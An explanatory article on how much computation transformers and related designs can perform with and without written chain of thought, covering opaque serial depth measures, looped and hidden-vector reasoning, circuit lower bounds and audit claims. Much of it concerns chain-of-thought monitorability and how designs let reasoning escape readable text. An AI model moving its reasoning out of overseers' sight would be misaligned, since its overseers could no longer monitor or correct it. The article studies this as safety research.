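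The text is also the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. Attention lets each layer use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, so information inside the network moves up or forward but never down. The token chosen at the top becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. Over a thousand tokens, an 80-layer model can therefore carry out a computation 80,000 layers long, in stretches of 80 layers linked by tokens.

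### What step-by-step text can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if they can write polynomially many tokens before answering.

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that rests on one cell of the tape, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head and looks up that symbol and its current state in a fixed table. The table determines which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next.

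The transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To produce the next token, it needs the symbol now under the head. One attention layer averages all the moves so far, and multiplying that average by the number of steps gives the head's position. Another layer finds the last step at which the head was on the same cell and copies the symbol written then, or the symbol in the prompt if the head has never been there. A feedforward network then looks up the machine's next step. The same few layers are enough however long the computation runs, though the numbers need enough precision to tell positions apart.

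The other half of the theorem is simpler. A computer can carry out each pass in polynomial time, so polynomially many passes cannot solve any problem outside P.

If the number of tokens in the step-by-step text grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little to what a transformer can compute in a single pass. A number proportional to the input length is enough for cup tracking and for every other task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input. With no limit on length, a transformer can run any program, a property called Turing completeness. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved this in 2019 for transformers with exact arithmetic.

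Low precision does not restore the limit. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision can use T written tokens to compute anything that a circuit of T two-input gates can. The transformer writes the gates' values one at a time, looking up two earlier values and combining them in each pass. Its vectors only have to be wide enough to tell the gates apart. Such a transformer cannot compute parity at every input length in a single pass, but it can by writing about one token per input bit.

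These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that any particular model has them. In 2024, Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini showed that one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, does. They reduced a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, to 2,027 text-rewriting rules, and found a system prompt under which the model applied every rule correctly. Anyone arguing that this model cannot run some program would therefore have to assume a limit on how much it writes.

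Deployed systems do have such caps, which limit the amount of work rather than the kind of task. A window of 131,072 tokens allows at most that many steps of the Turing-machine construction, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a millisecond. But a model that can save notes to a file and read them back is not confined to its window. If it can also run code, it needs very few steps of its own. For example, it can find the parity of a million bits by writing a one-line program. The interpreter that runs the program is then part of the system, and a bound on the transformer's layers does not cover it.

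### Loops and hidden vectors

Designers can also lengthen the computation without producing any text. In a looped transformer, each token passes through the same block of layers several times before the model outputs anything. Running a block of 60 layers twice gives 120 layers in sequence but needs the weights of only 60. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that padded transformers repeating a block about (log n)ᵏ times can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth (log n)ᵏ can solve, when simple rules generate the circuits.

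Meta's COCONUT, published in 2024, goes further by replacing the text itself. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds the vector at the top of the network back in at the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits from one pass to the next, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers can carry 131,072. Unlike with a token, people have no ready way to read the vector.

In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in its new model, Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*). Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than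 about other companies taking the technique further.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that looping does not by itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, so a model may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but a larger ordinary model with more layers would have the same effect. The disagreement is therefore about how much hidden computation a model does, and settling it requires a way to count hidden steps across different designs.

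### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose such a count in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They aim to make precise the idea that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. Counting layers would not work, because it is unclear what counts as a layer in an unfamiliar design.

The definition of opaque serial depth treats a whole run of a system, with every pass and every token fed back in, as one large circuit. Someone marks the points that people can read, such as the prompt and each token of text. A function computes each of these points from the readable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth that any of these functions needs.

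The depth a function needs is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. Each gate may combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a huge table of answers could replace any network at a small depth.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth. They trace every path through the network's own operations from one readable point to the next and count the gates on the longest path. Adding k numbers counts as log₂ k levels, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

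Their worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output.

| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add up | Apply ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. The first layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add, and each later layer adds four numbers, which takes two levels.

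Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same rules to Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, and counted each token as readable. The attention layers that span the whole prompt add up a term for every token, so the depth rises slightly with the prompt length T.

| Model | Layers | Depth formula | Depth at maximum prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
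| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The total is between 170 and 190 levels per layer in all four models, so within this family the measure adds little information beyond the number of layers.

The researchers also released a program that does the calculation in seconds from a model's code, without its trained weights. It overestimates the hand-calculated figures by about 28 percent, partly because it follows the code literally and doesn't merge steps where it could. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixtures of experts are probably shallower, but the comparison is loose because their example has 28 layers while Gemma has 48, and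 they assumed a prompt of only 512 tokens.

The measure separates kinds of design much more sharply. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens and C the number of hidden reasoning steps. The last column uses Gemma 3 27B's dimensions and 1,000 hidden steps, and omits constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,860 |
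| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.7 million |
| Chain of hidden vectors, as in COCONUT | L × C × (log T + log D) | 1.9 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | no bound from L, T and D | none |

These are also upper bounds, and a better circuit design can lower them. Mamba, for example, normally updates its state one token at a time, but a circuit can merge these updates in pairs, as with the cup shuffles, so the depth grows only with log T rather than in proportion to T.

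The result also depends heavily on which points count as readable. If each vector in a chain of hidden vectors counted as readable, the depth would fall to that of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the computation from a given point, and whether training pushed its contents towards human language. They concede that there is no clean definition of "readable".

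A readable point may also fail to explain the computation. Text diffusion models write a whole draft at once and revise it repeatedly. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. Such a model can still have low opaque serial depth, because every draft is readable.

### Redwood's version

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace much of this judgement with a rule. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. An output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

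- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as prose.
- Almost all the possible outputs got their meaning from that first stage of training. A design that adds new symbols or passes on vectors fails this condition.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a different type of data.

Ordinary later training does not change the verdict, even if it makes the text hard to follow. Sheffield and colleagues intended this because they want a figure that a company can calculate before training a model. The figure therefore measures how much computation lies between pieces of text, not how informative the text is.

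They also changed the circuit so that each gate may apply any function to two 32-bit values to produce one 32-bit value, and they capped the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit is polynomial in the number of weights, so it describes growth and has no definite meaning for a single model. The fixed cap can be applied to a single model, and it rules out a complete table of answers for inputs of 87 bits or more.

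For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

For Llama 3.1 70B, whose width is 8,192, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 levels at full context length. With a context of one token, it would give 5,520. Lengthening the context therefore makes little difference. Widening the model also makes little difference, since doubling the width adds only four levels per layer.

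For Gemma 3 1B, the two versions give very different totals.

| Part of the model | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 22 layers with a 512-token window | 169 | 73 |
| Each of 4 layers that span the whole prompt | 181 | 79 |
| Everything else | 48 | 32 |
| Total | 4,490 | 1,954 |

The model is the same, so the difference comes from how the levels are counted. Multiplying 1,152 numbers by fixed weights and adding them up takes 12 levels by the first method, one for the multiplication and 11 for the sum. In the Redwood version, the multiplication is part of the first gate. Two 16-bit numbers also fit into one 32-bit value, so that gate can combine four numbers and the whole operation takes 10 levels. Sheffield and colleagues also run the steps that rescale the vectors alongside other work instead of before it.

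Their method gives a misleadingly high depth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they call this a flaw in the definition. In each of its 61 layers, the model twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200. But with so few numbers and no learned weights, the procedure could hardly carry out any reasoning. Without it, the longest path is 25 percent shorter. Gates that take 256-bit values would compute the whole procedure in one step, but they could also do the same for small learned parts of the network, so the definition would need further changes.

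### From a depth figure to an excluded task

Suppose an auditor accepts that Gemma 3 1B has an opaque serial depth of at most 1,954. To conclude that the model cannot do some task without writing anything down, the auditor also needs a proof that the task requires a greater depth, and no such proof is available for practical tasks.

The classic lower bounds on depth come from formulas, which are circuits that use each gate's output only once. Unrolling a circuit of depth d gives a formula with at most 2ᵈ inputs, counting repeats, so a function that needs formulas with many inputs also needs deep circuits. In the 1990s Johan Håstad proved that Andreev's function, the table look-up that Kane and Williams later used for threshold circuits, needs formulas with nearly n³ inputs if the gates are AND, OR and NOT. Circuits for it therefore need a depth of at least about 3 log₂ n, which is about 60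 for a million bits. If the gates can also compute exclusive-or, the classic bound is only about 2 log₂ n, or less than 40.

A bound would have to be about 98 log₂ n to reach 1,954 at a million bits. A bound that eventually exceeded every multiple of log n would show that the function is outside NC1. Nobody has proved such a bound for any problem in P, or even in NP.

Even the figure of 60 does not fully apply to 32-bit gates, because it counts gates that handle single bits, and one 32-bit gate can replace many levels of those. The simplest bound for 32-bit gates follows from having to read the input. A circuit of depth D can depend on at most 2^D input values. A million bits fill 31,250 values of 32 bits each, so any function that uses all the bits needs a depth of at least 15.

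Many tasks that look sequential need little depth. One 32-bit gate can combine two cup shuffles into one, so 20 levels are enough for a million shuffles. Sorting a million numbers takes 210 levels with a method that Ken Batcher published in 1968, about a ninth of the 1,954-level bound for Gemma 3 1B. That bound therefore doesn't rule out Gemma doing either task in one pass, though these examples don't show that it can.

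Conjectures can give much stronger limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the example of planning when actions have uncertain results. Most theorists believe that P contains problems that shallow circuits of polynomial size cannot solve. If so, some versions of this planning problem are among them. This limit also describes only growth and gives no figure for any particular length.

In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a cryptographic puzzle in which the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two secret primes. Nobody has published a way to speed this up much by working in parallel without knowing the primes. If none exists, a model with an opaque serial depth of 17,000 cannot do ten million such squarings without writing down intermediate results. Auditors would like a numerical limit of this kind,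 but few would worry about a model doing this particular task.

Sheffield and colleagues argue that the most dangerous projects would also require long chains of reasoning, because they involve developing and revising a plan. That is plausible for people, but nobody has shown how many levels of computation a plan requires. A network might also recognise a familiar situation and recall a workable plan without working through the steps.

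### Depth as a way to compare designs

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls the measure a "minimally-invasive proxy" for how much hidden reasoning an architecture may allow. Supporters of the measure don't offer it as proof that a model lacks an ability. The proposal recommends that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way, which cancels out most of the arbitrary choices in the counting.

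This defence works best for large differences. Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. Among these models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If that continues and training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise by about 22 percent a year and double every three to four years. A switch to a thousand steps of hidden-vector reasoning would multiply depth by a thousand at once, too large a jump for any reasonable change in the counting rules to hide.

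Smaller differences are harder to interpret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has stated that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. If he counts depth the same way for each model, this rules out long chains of hidden vectors in Astra, but not looping. Outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's later models may have been shallower, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. The two published figures for Gemma 3 1B also differ by more than a factor of two.

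The figures being compared are also upper bounds. If a new design has twice the bound of an old one, the functions it computes may still need no more depth, because analysts may simply have found a shallower circuit for the old design.

### What models can do without writing anything down

Researchers can also measure hidden reasoning directly, by making a model answer immediately. In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould and colleagues did this with a large set of tests and estimated how long people take on each task. A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which it succeeds half the time. They estimated GPT-5.5's horizon without a chain of thought at 3 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from about 50 seconds to an hour.

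Astra did so well on the same tests that the method could barely estimate its horizon. It scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and a direct fit to the short-answer tests gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. To get a usable estimate, the researchers who tested it added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This gave about 19 minutes, and they consider anything from 8 minutes to an hour possible. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which nobody has checked.

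The horizon also varies widely between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. Astra's was around 24 minutes for competition mathematics but only 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle. Astra correctly answered every question that chained together up to ten look-ups, while GPT-5.5 answered 63 percent. Ten look-ups in a list of a thousand entries need a circuit only about 110 levels deep, which is well within the depth available to any large model.

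These measurements give a lower limit on hidden ability, because a different prompt or further training might bring out more. The depth figure is an upper limit on sequential computation between readable points. An auditor can't easily compare the two, because the measurements are in minutes of human work and the depth figure is in levels of gates.

A model's depth and its ability to answer without a chain of thought can change separately. If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, yet it far outperforms GPT-5.5 on many tests of this ability. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does lower perplexity (better text prediction by the base model). Evidence collected in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought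 monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also shows a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. A company can lower perplexity with more data or better training without changing the depth.

Padding has a similar effect. When the researchers appended 500 counting tokens to each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77 percent to about 89 percent. The extra tokens added almost nothing to its opaque serial depth.

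## Worst-case failure, approximate success and what training finds

Gould and colleagues place a task within a model's time horizon if the model succeeds half the time. Most of the theorems about circuits are compatible with that success rate, because they rule out only perfect accuracy across all inputs. Much lower success rates can matter too. An attacker can test every exploit a model proposes, so a model that finds a working exploit once in a hundred attempts is already useful.

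### Barely better than guessing

Theorists measure approximate success by correlation. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* defines the correlation between two yes-or-no functions as the distance between ½ and the fraction of inputs on which they agree, weighting all n-bit inputs equally. A circuit that always answers "odd" has correlation 0 with parity, because exactly half of all n-bit strings have an odd number of 1s. A circuit that computes parity perfectly has correlation ½.

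The paper bounds a circuit's correlation with parity as follows. Suppose we pick a random n-bit string and then flip one of its bits at random. The parity changes, so the circuit can be right on both strings only if its output changes too. If the circuit is wrong on a fraction q of all strings, it is right on both with probability at least 1 − 2q. The circuit's average sensitivity A is the number of bits whose flip would change its output, averaged over all strings, so the output changes with probability A/n. Therefore 1 − 2q is at most A/n, and the circuit is right on at most a fraction ½ + A/(2n) of strings.

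Parity has average sensitivity n. The average sensitivity of a single threshold gate is at most about 0.8√n, the value for a majority vote. One gate can therefore give the right parity for at most 50.04 percent of million-bit strings, whatever its weights.

Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan proved a similar limit for deeper circuits in *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2018). If a threshold circuit of depth d has noticeably fewer than n^(1/(2(d−1))) gates, its correlation with parity approaches zero as n grows, whatever its weights.

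Their proof picks inputs at random and fixes each by a coin toss. A theorem of Yuval Peres shows that if a fraction p of the inputs stays free, a threshold gate agrees with some constant on all but a fraction of about √p of the settings of those free inputs, on average. Replacing s first-layer gates with constants therefore adds a total error of about s√p, which is small if p is well below 1/s². Each round removes one layer and leaves slightly less than a fraction 1/s² of the inputs free. If s^(2(d−1)) is well below n, some inputs are still free when only the output gate is left, and a single gate computes parity little better than guessing.

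Impagliazzo and colleagues' worst-case bound on gates has the same exponent, but their proof doesn't cover typical strings. They choose the restriction based on the circuit's weights, and Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan point out that the resulting strings look almost nothing like uniformly random ones. The circuit might fail only on those unusual strings.

Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan also bounded the number of wires. For each depth d there is some ε > 0 such that a circuit with at most n^(1+ε) wires computes parity correctly on at most a ½ + 1/n^ε fraction of strings. Such a circuit can have more than n gates, so the small errors from replacing them could add up to more than 1. The proof avoids this problem by showing that most gates come extremely close to a constant, then fixing every input to the few that do not. For the version of Andreev's function that encodes its table, the margin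 over guessing is even smaller, at most 1/2^(n^ε).

The next table compares exact and approximate success at computing the parity of a million bits. The last two columns come from circuits that Siu, Roychowdhury and Kailath built from majority gates. All figures omit constant factors.

| Depth | Gates below which a circuit barely beats guessing | Gates that suffice for almost every string | Gates that suffice for every string |
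|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 32 | 95 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 10 | 2 | 22 | 46 |

A circuit that is right on almost all strings needs far fewer gates than one that is always right, because most random strings have nearly the same number of ones. A million coin tosses give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads 99.99 percent of the time, so the two-layer counting construction needs only about 4,000 first-layer gates to cover that range. With 20 gates it covers about 20 possible counts, which account for 1.7 percent of strings. It is right on those and on half of the rest, or 50.8 percent in total. At ten layers the bound excludes nothing, since any ten-layer circuit has at least ten gates.

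For sigmoid networks with polynomial weights and noticeable separation, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* proves nearly the same limit. A network with s units, d layers and n input bits has average sensitivity at most s^(1−1/d) × n^(1−1/(2d)), multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n but is enormous in practice. The factor includes n^(2/log log n), with logarithms to base 2. This term keeps the bound above n, where it excludes nothing, until the input is longer than 2²⁵⁶ bits for a two-layer network or 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ bits for a three-layer network.

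### Why such limits are rare

The limits from missing connections and fixed memory also rule out success on average, because the network lacks the information it needs. It is much harder to prove that a network with all the information can't process it well enough to beat guessing.

For parity, a sufficiently strong worst-case limit would also rule out circuits that do only slightly better than chance. Suppose a circuit is right on 51 percent of strings. To find the parity of any given string, one can flip a random selection of its bits, run the circuit on the result, and reverse the answer if the number of flips was odd. Each run is right with probability 51 percent whatever the original string was, so a majority vote over many runs is almost always right. A designer can build the flips into the weights without adding gates, and the vote adds only one gate and one layer.

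An average-case success would therefore give an exact circuit, but the vote needs about 3.5 billion copies of the original circuit to be right on every string of a million bits. The known worst-case lower bounds for parity at three or more layers are a few thousand gates at most, so they do not rule out a circuit that large, and theorists have had to prove the average-case bounds separately.

Nisan's communication method shows that circuits of any depth with noticeably fewer than n threshold gates have exponentially small correlation with some functions, as Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan note. The method does not work for parity, for either correlation or worst-case bounds.

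The bounds also assume that inputs are uniformly random. If every input has at most ten 1s, then ten counting gates and an output gate compute parity perfectly at any length. People's prompts are nothing like random bit strings, and nobody can specify the distribution of prompts that a deployed model will receive. A network that barely beats guessing on random strings may be reliable on the inputs people give it.

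### Weights that exist but are hard to reach

A trained model can also lack an ability that its architecture permits. Parity in transformers is the best-studied case. Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that compute parity at every length, but they could not train a transformer to learn such a solution. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and generalize to longer strings.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to average sensitivity. Attention dilutes the effect of any single bit, so a later step must magnify it for the answer to flip. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which makes small differences large when the spread is tiny.

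Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer whose weights stay within a fixed size can compute parity only if the average squared magnification grows at least in proportion to √(n/log n). Their bound requires no such growth for a majority vote, whose average sensitivity is only about √n, or for reporting the first bit, whose average sensitivity is 1.

A network that divides by a tiny number is fragile, since a slight change in its weights can change that number by a large factor. Hahn and Rofin measure this with sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance in a random direction. With answers coded as +1 and −1, they proved that a wide transformer that computes parity has a sharpness of at least close to 1 on long enough inputs, however small the move. A network that always outputs 0, whatever the parity, also has a squared error of 1.

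This theorem also covers all weights, but it limits robustness rather than ability. Weights that compute parity exist, but almost all the weights near them fail on long strings. Training reduces the error in small steps, so it has little to guide it towards such an isolated point. However, the theorem describes only the weights around a solution and does not prove that training can't reach it. It also covers only encoders and does not give the string length at which failures begin.

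To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on strings of 4 to 30 bits with four target functions (parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits), repeating each run from ten random starting points. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other three functions.

Training did sometimes find a solution to parity. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, the error dropped suddenly and the sharpness jumped at the same moment. Hahn and Rofin discarded unsuccessful runs, so the experiments show what solutions look like but not how often training fails to find them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work on a "shortcut" solution, in which the feedforward network memorises which counts are odd. That function goes up and down with every count, so it is sharply curved.

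The preference for less sensitive functions also affects how a model fills gaps in its data. Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 ten-bit strings at random and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the true ones, especially with the smallest training sets. New transformers trained on those learned functions reached flatter solutions than transformers trained on the true functions.

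Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the problem. If a model records the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and one more bit. With this format, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. Chain of thought therefore has a benefit that theories of expressive power do not capture. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that chain of thought helps transformers with parity even though a single forward pass could in principle compute parity.

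### From short strings to long ones

A model generalises in length if it performs a task on longer inputs than it saw in training. Hahn and Rofin's theorem explains why transformers rarely do this for parity. Training on short strings can leave the weights slightly away from an exact solution, and any such error eventually matters as strings get longer. Transformers trained on majority votes generalise well to longer strings.

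In 2024 Xinting Huang and colleagues, including Hahn, proposed a way to predict when a network will generalise to longer inputs on a task. Their test is whether the task can be solved by a program in a variant of C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations count and compare tokens in the same way at every length. They proved that if it can, an idealised learner that favours simple weights will get all longer inputs right once its training inputs are long enough.

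They then trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models continued to succeed at majority and at copying strings without repeated tokens, but failed at parity and at copying strings with repeated tokens. These results fit the predictions, but the proof concerns the idealised learner, so it doesn't show that real training must fail on a task that has no such program. A designer could also change how the model represents positions.

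### Tracking shuffles in trained networks

Cup tracking allows a closer comparison between theory and training, because in theory the length of list a transformer can handle depends on its number of layers. In 2024, William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal trained networks of different depths on lists of shuffles and recorded the fewest layers each design needed to exceed 90 percent accuracy. Transformers and Mamba models needed more layers as the lists got longer, while a conventional recurrent network did not.

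In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal measured how the number of layers a transformer needs grows with the number of shuffles. Each doubling of the shuffles took just under five more layers, close to the four that their construction uses. Doubling the width increased the length the networks could handle by only a small, fixed amount. The trained networks followed the predicted pattern, but this does not give an auditor a limit for any particular depth. A network that failed at some length might still have succeeded with more training, which the theory does not rule out.

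Tests of large language models usually let the model write out its steps. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) uses tests of this kind to measure how accuracy falls as tasks get longer. Its tasks require 5 to 50 steps of moving around a grid, following chains of aliases or working out nested social relations, with 40 trials at each length. It fits the results with the formula p^N, where p is the chance of getting each step right and N is the number of steps. If p is 0.97, the chance of completing the task halves about every 23 steps.

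Making models record the full state after each step did not noticeably improve their accuracy. With 40 trials, a score of 50 percent is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain. Within each type of task, the average step at which a model first went wrong predicted its accuracy better than its number of parameters did. The formula describes a trained model's error rate and does not rule out raising p, the chance of getting each step right, through training. If p were 0.999, the model's chance of success would fall to half at 693 steps.

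### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, argues that beyond a certain reasoning depth, which Guo puts at 19 to 31 steps, architecture sets a ceiling on accuracy that no amount of training can raise. If correct, this would give auditors a much firmer number. A conference paper with the same main title by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reports the same range but makes a more limited argument.

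Guo and colleagues measured the range by testing twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the paper's main test, a model must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping adjacent items. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles at depth 10, 34 percent at depth 30 and fewer than 10 percent beyond depth 50. Its success rate fell to 50 percent at a depth of about 22, and across all twelve models this depth ranged from 19 to 31. On puzzles deeper than 20, the models solved 17 to 42 percent unaided and 76 to 94 percent when they could call a search program.

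The horizon depends largely on the choice of 50 percent. If GPT-4o has to be right 95 percent of the time, the paper's formula gives a horizon of about 2.4 steps. The horizon also varies with the task. Qwen-2.5 7B has a horizon of 19 on the paper's puzzles, but 25 to 27 on the thesis's tests of addition, proof checking and navigation.

The paper's theorem starts from an assumption about errors. With the values used for GPT-4o, the model goes wrong at step i with probability 0.02 + 0.001i, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance of completing m steps without an error is then at most

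e^(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m+1)),

which falls to one half at about 22 steps. The derivation is sound, but Guo and colleagues obtained those values by fitting the accuracy data. The match with the measured horizon is therefore not an independent test. They also state that the bound covers only error-free reasoning, and they do not claim that it limits how often the final answer is right.

Guo and colleagues looked for a limit in the architecture itself. Under further assumptions, they bounded how many states a single attention layer can distinguish. For a model of roughly GPT-4o's presumed size, the bound is about 2^18,425 states, whereas keeping track of 16 items requires only about 2^44. They acknowledge that this limit does not cause the failures. They suggest instead that attention becomes less focused as the text grows, but they estimate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about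 11 percent of the rise in errors.

The stronger theorem, in the thesis, states that fine-tuning cannot raise accuracy at depth d above an amount proportional to d*/d, where d* is the horizon. The proof assumes that the original model has some baseline error ε at each step and that errors compound in a particular way. The resulting horizon is proportional to (1/ε) × ln(1/(2ε)). If training reduced ε from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the horizon would grow about 39-fold. Guo notes that the baseline error varies with the training data. The ceiling is therefore fixed only if further training leaves that error unchanged, and whether it must is the question at issue.

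The measured figures also describe a different quantity from the one in the theorem. The thesis defines reasoning depth as the number of written steps multiplied by the number of layers. By that definition, a single step of the 32-layer Llama-2 7B already has a depth of 32, which exceeds the model's reported horizon of about 27. The figures therefore make sense only as numbers of steps.

The evidence from fine-tuning is also thin. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of ideal length and gained 0.9 percentage points on puzzles deeper than 20. They used one model and one method, and say that larger models and datasets are needed to tell a lack of capacity from a lack of data. The thesis reports a gain of 3.2 points in a similar experiment and presents it as support for the theorem. But at the relevant depth of 40, the theorem's formula allows accuracy of around 68 percent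 even before its unstated constant is included, so a far larger gain would have been just as consistent with it.

A ceiling that held for all weights would also conflict with proofs about chain of thought. The swapping puzzles can be solved in the fewest possible swaps by repeatedly swapping the first two neighbours that are in the wrong order and writing down the new order each time. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow such a rule for any number of steps, if its numbers are precise enough to tell positions apart. Some weights would therefore solve puzzles that need well over 31 steps, and the horizon describes how reliably particular trained models carry out the task.

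### What retraining can change

A limit that covers all weights still holds after any fine-tuning, as long as the architecture stays the same. This includes the average-case bounds for parity, so no new data can make a two-layer circuit with 20 threshold gates reliable on random strings of a million bits. A model's failure to learn a task does not show that other weights would fail too. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that a model is large enough for a task but gradient descent cannot reach a solution because the loss landscape is too rugged. A different method, or working out the weights by hand as Chiang and Cholak did, might avoid that obstacle.

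The difference matters most when someone else can retrain the model. For example, new training data greatly improved S and colleagues' embedding models without changing what their architecture could express.

Even a proved failure to learn can depend on the order of the examples. In 2023 Emmanuel Abbe, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Aryo Lotfi studied networks learning the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits from a mixture of strings, some with few 1s and some with many. They proved that, in some cases, a two-layer ReLU network can learn the function if it sees the strings with few 1s first. In those cases, if the same examples arrive in mixed order, no fully connected network, even a wider or deeper one, can learn it in the same number of steps with noisy gradient descent.

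## Turning an architectural limit into an audit claim

To claim that a system cannot do something whatever its weights, an auditor has to connect a theorem about an architecture to the system in use. This takes six steps:

1. Define the system, including any loop that feeds its outputs back in and any tools or memory it can use.
2. Confirm that the deployed system has the stated architecture.
3. Write the behaviour as a function, and state what success rate would matter.
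4. Show that any system that performs the behaviour could also compute the theorem's function with a small, known amount of extra circuitry.
5. Apply a bound that excludes the function at the system's actual size and precision.
6. State the margin, meaning how much the system could grow before the bound stopped excluding the function.

Suppose an auditor uses the memory limit on recurrent models to claim that a model with 32,000 bits of state cannot repeat back 3,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Those tokens carry about 46,800 bits, so the claim has a margin and would still hold if the state were 46 percent larger. It would fail if the model had a tool that let it save the text to a file.

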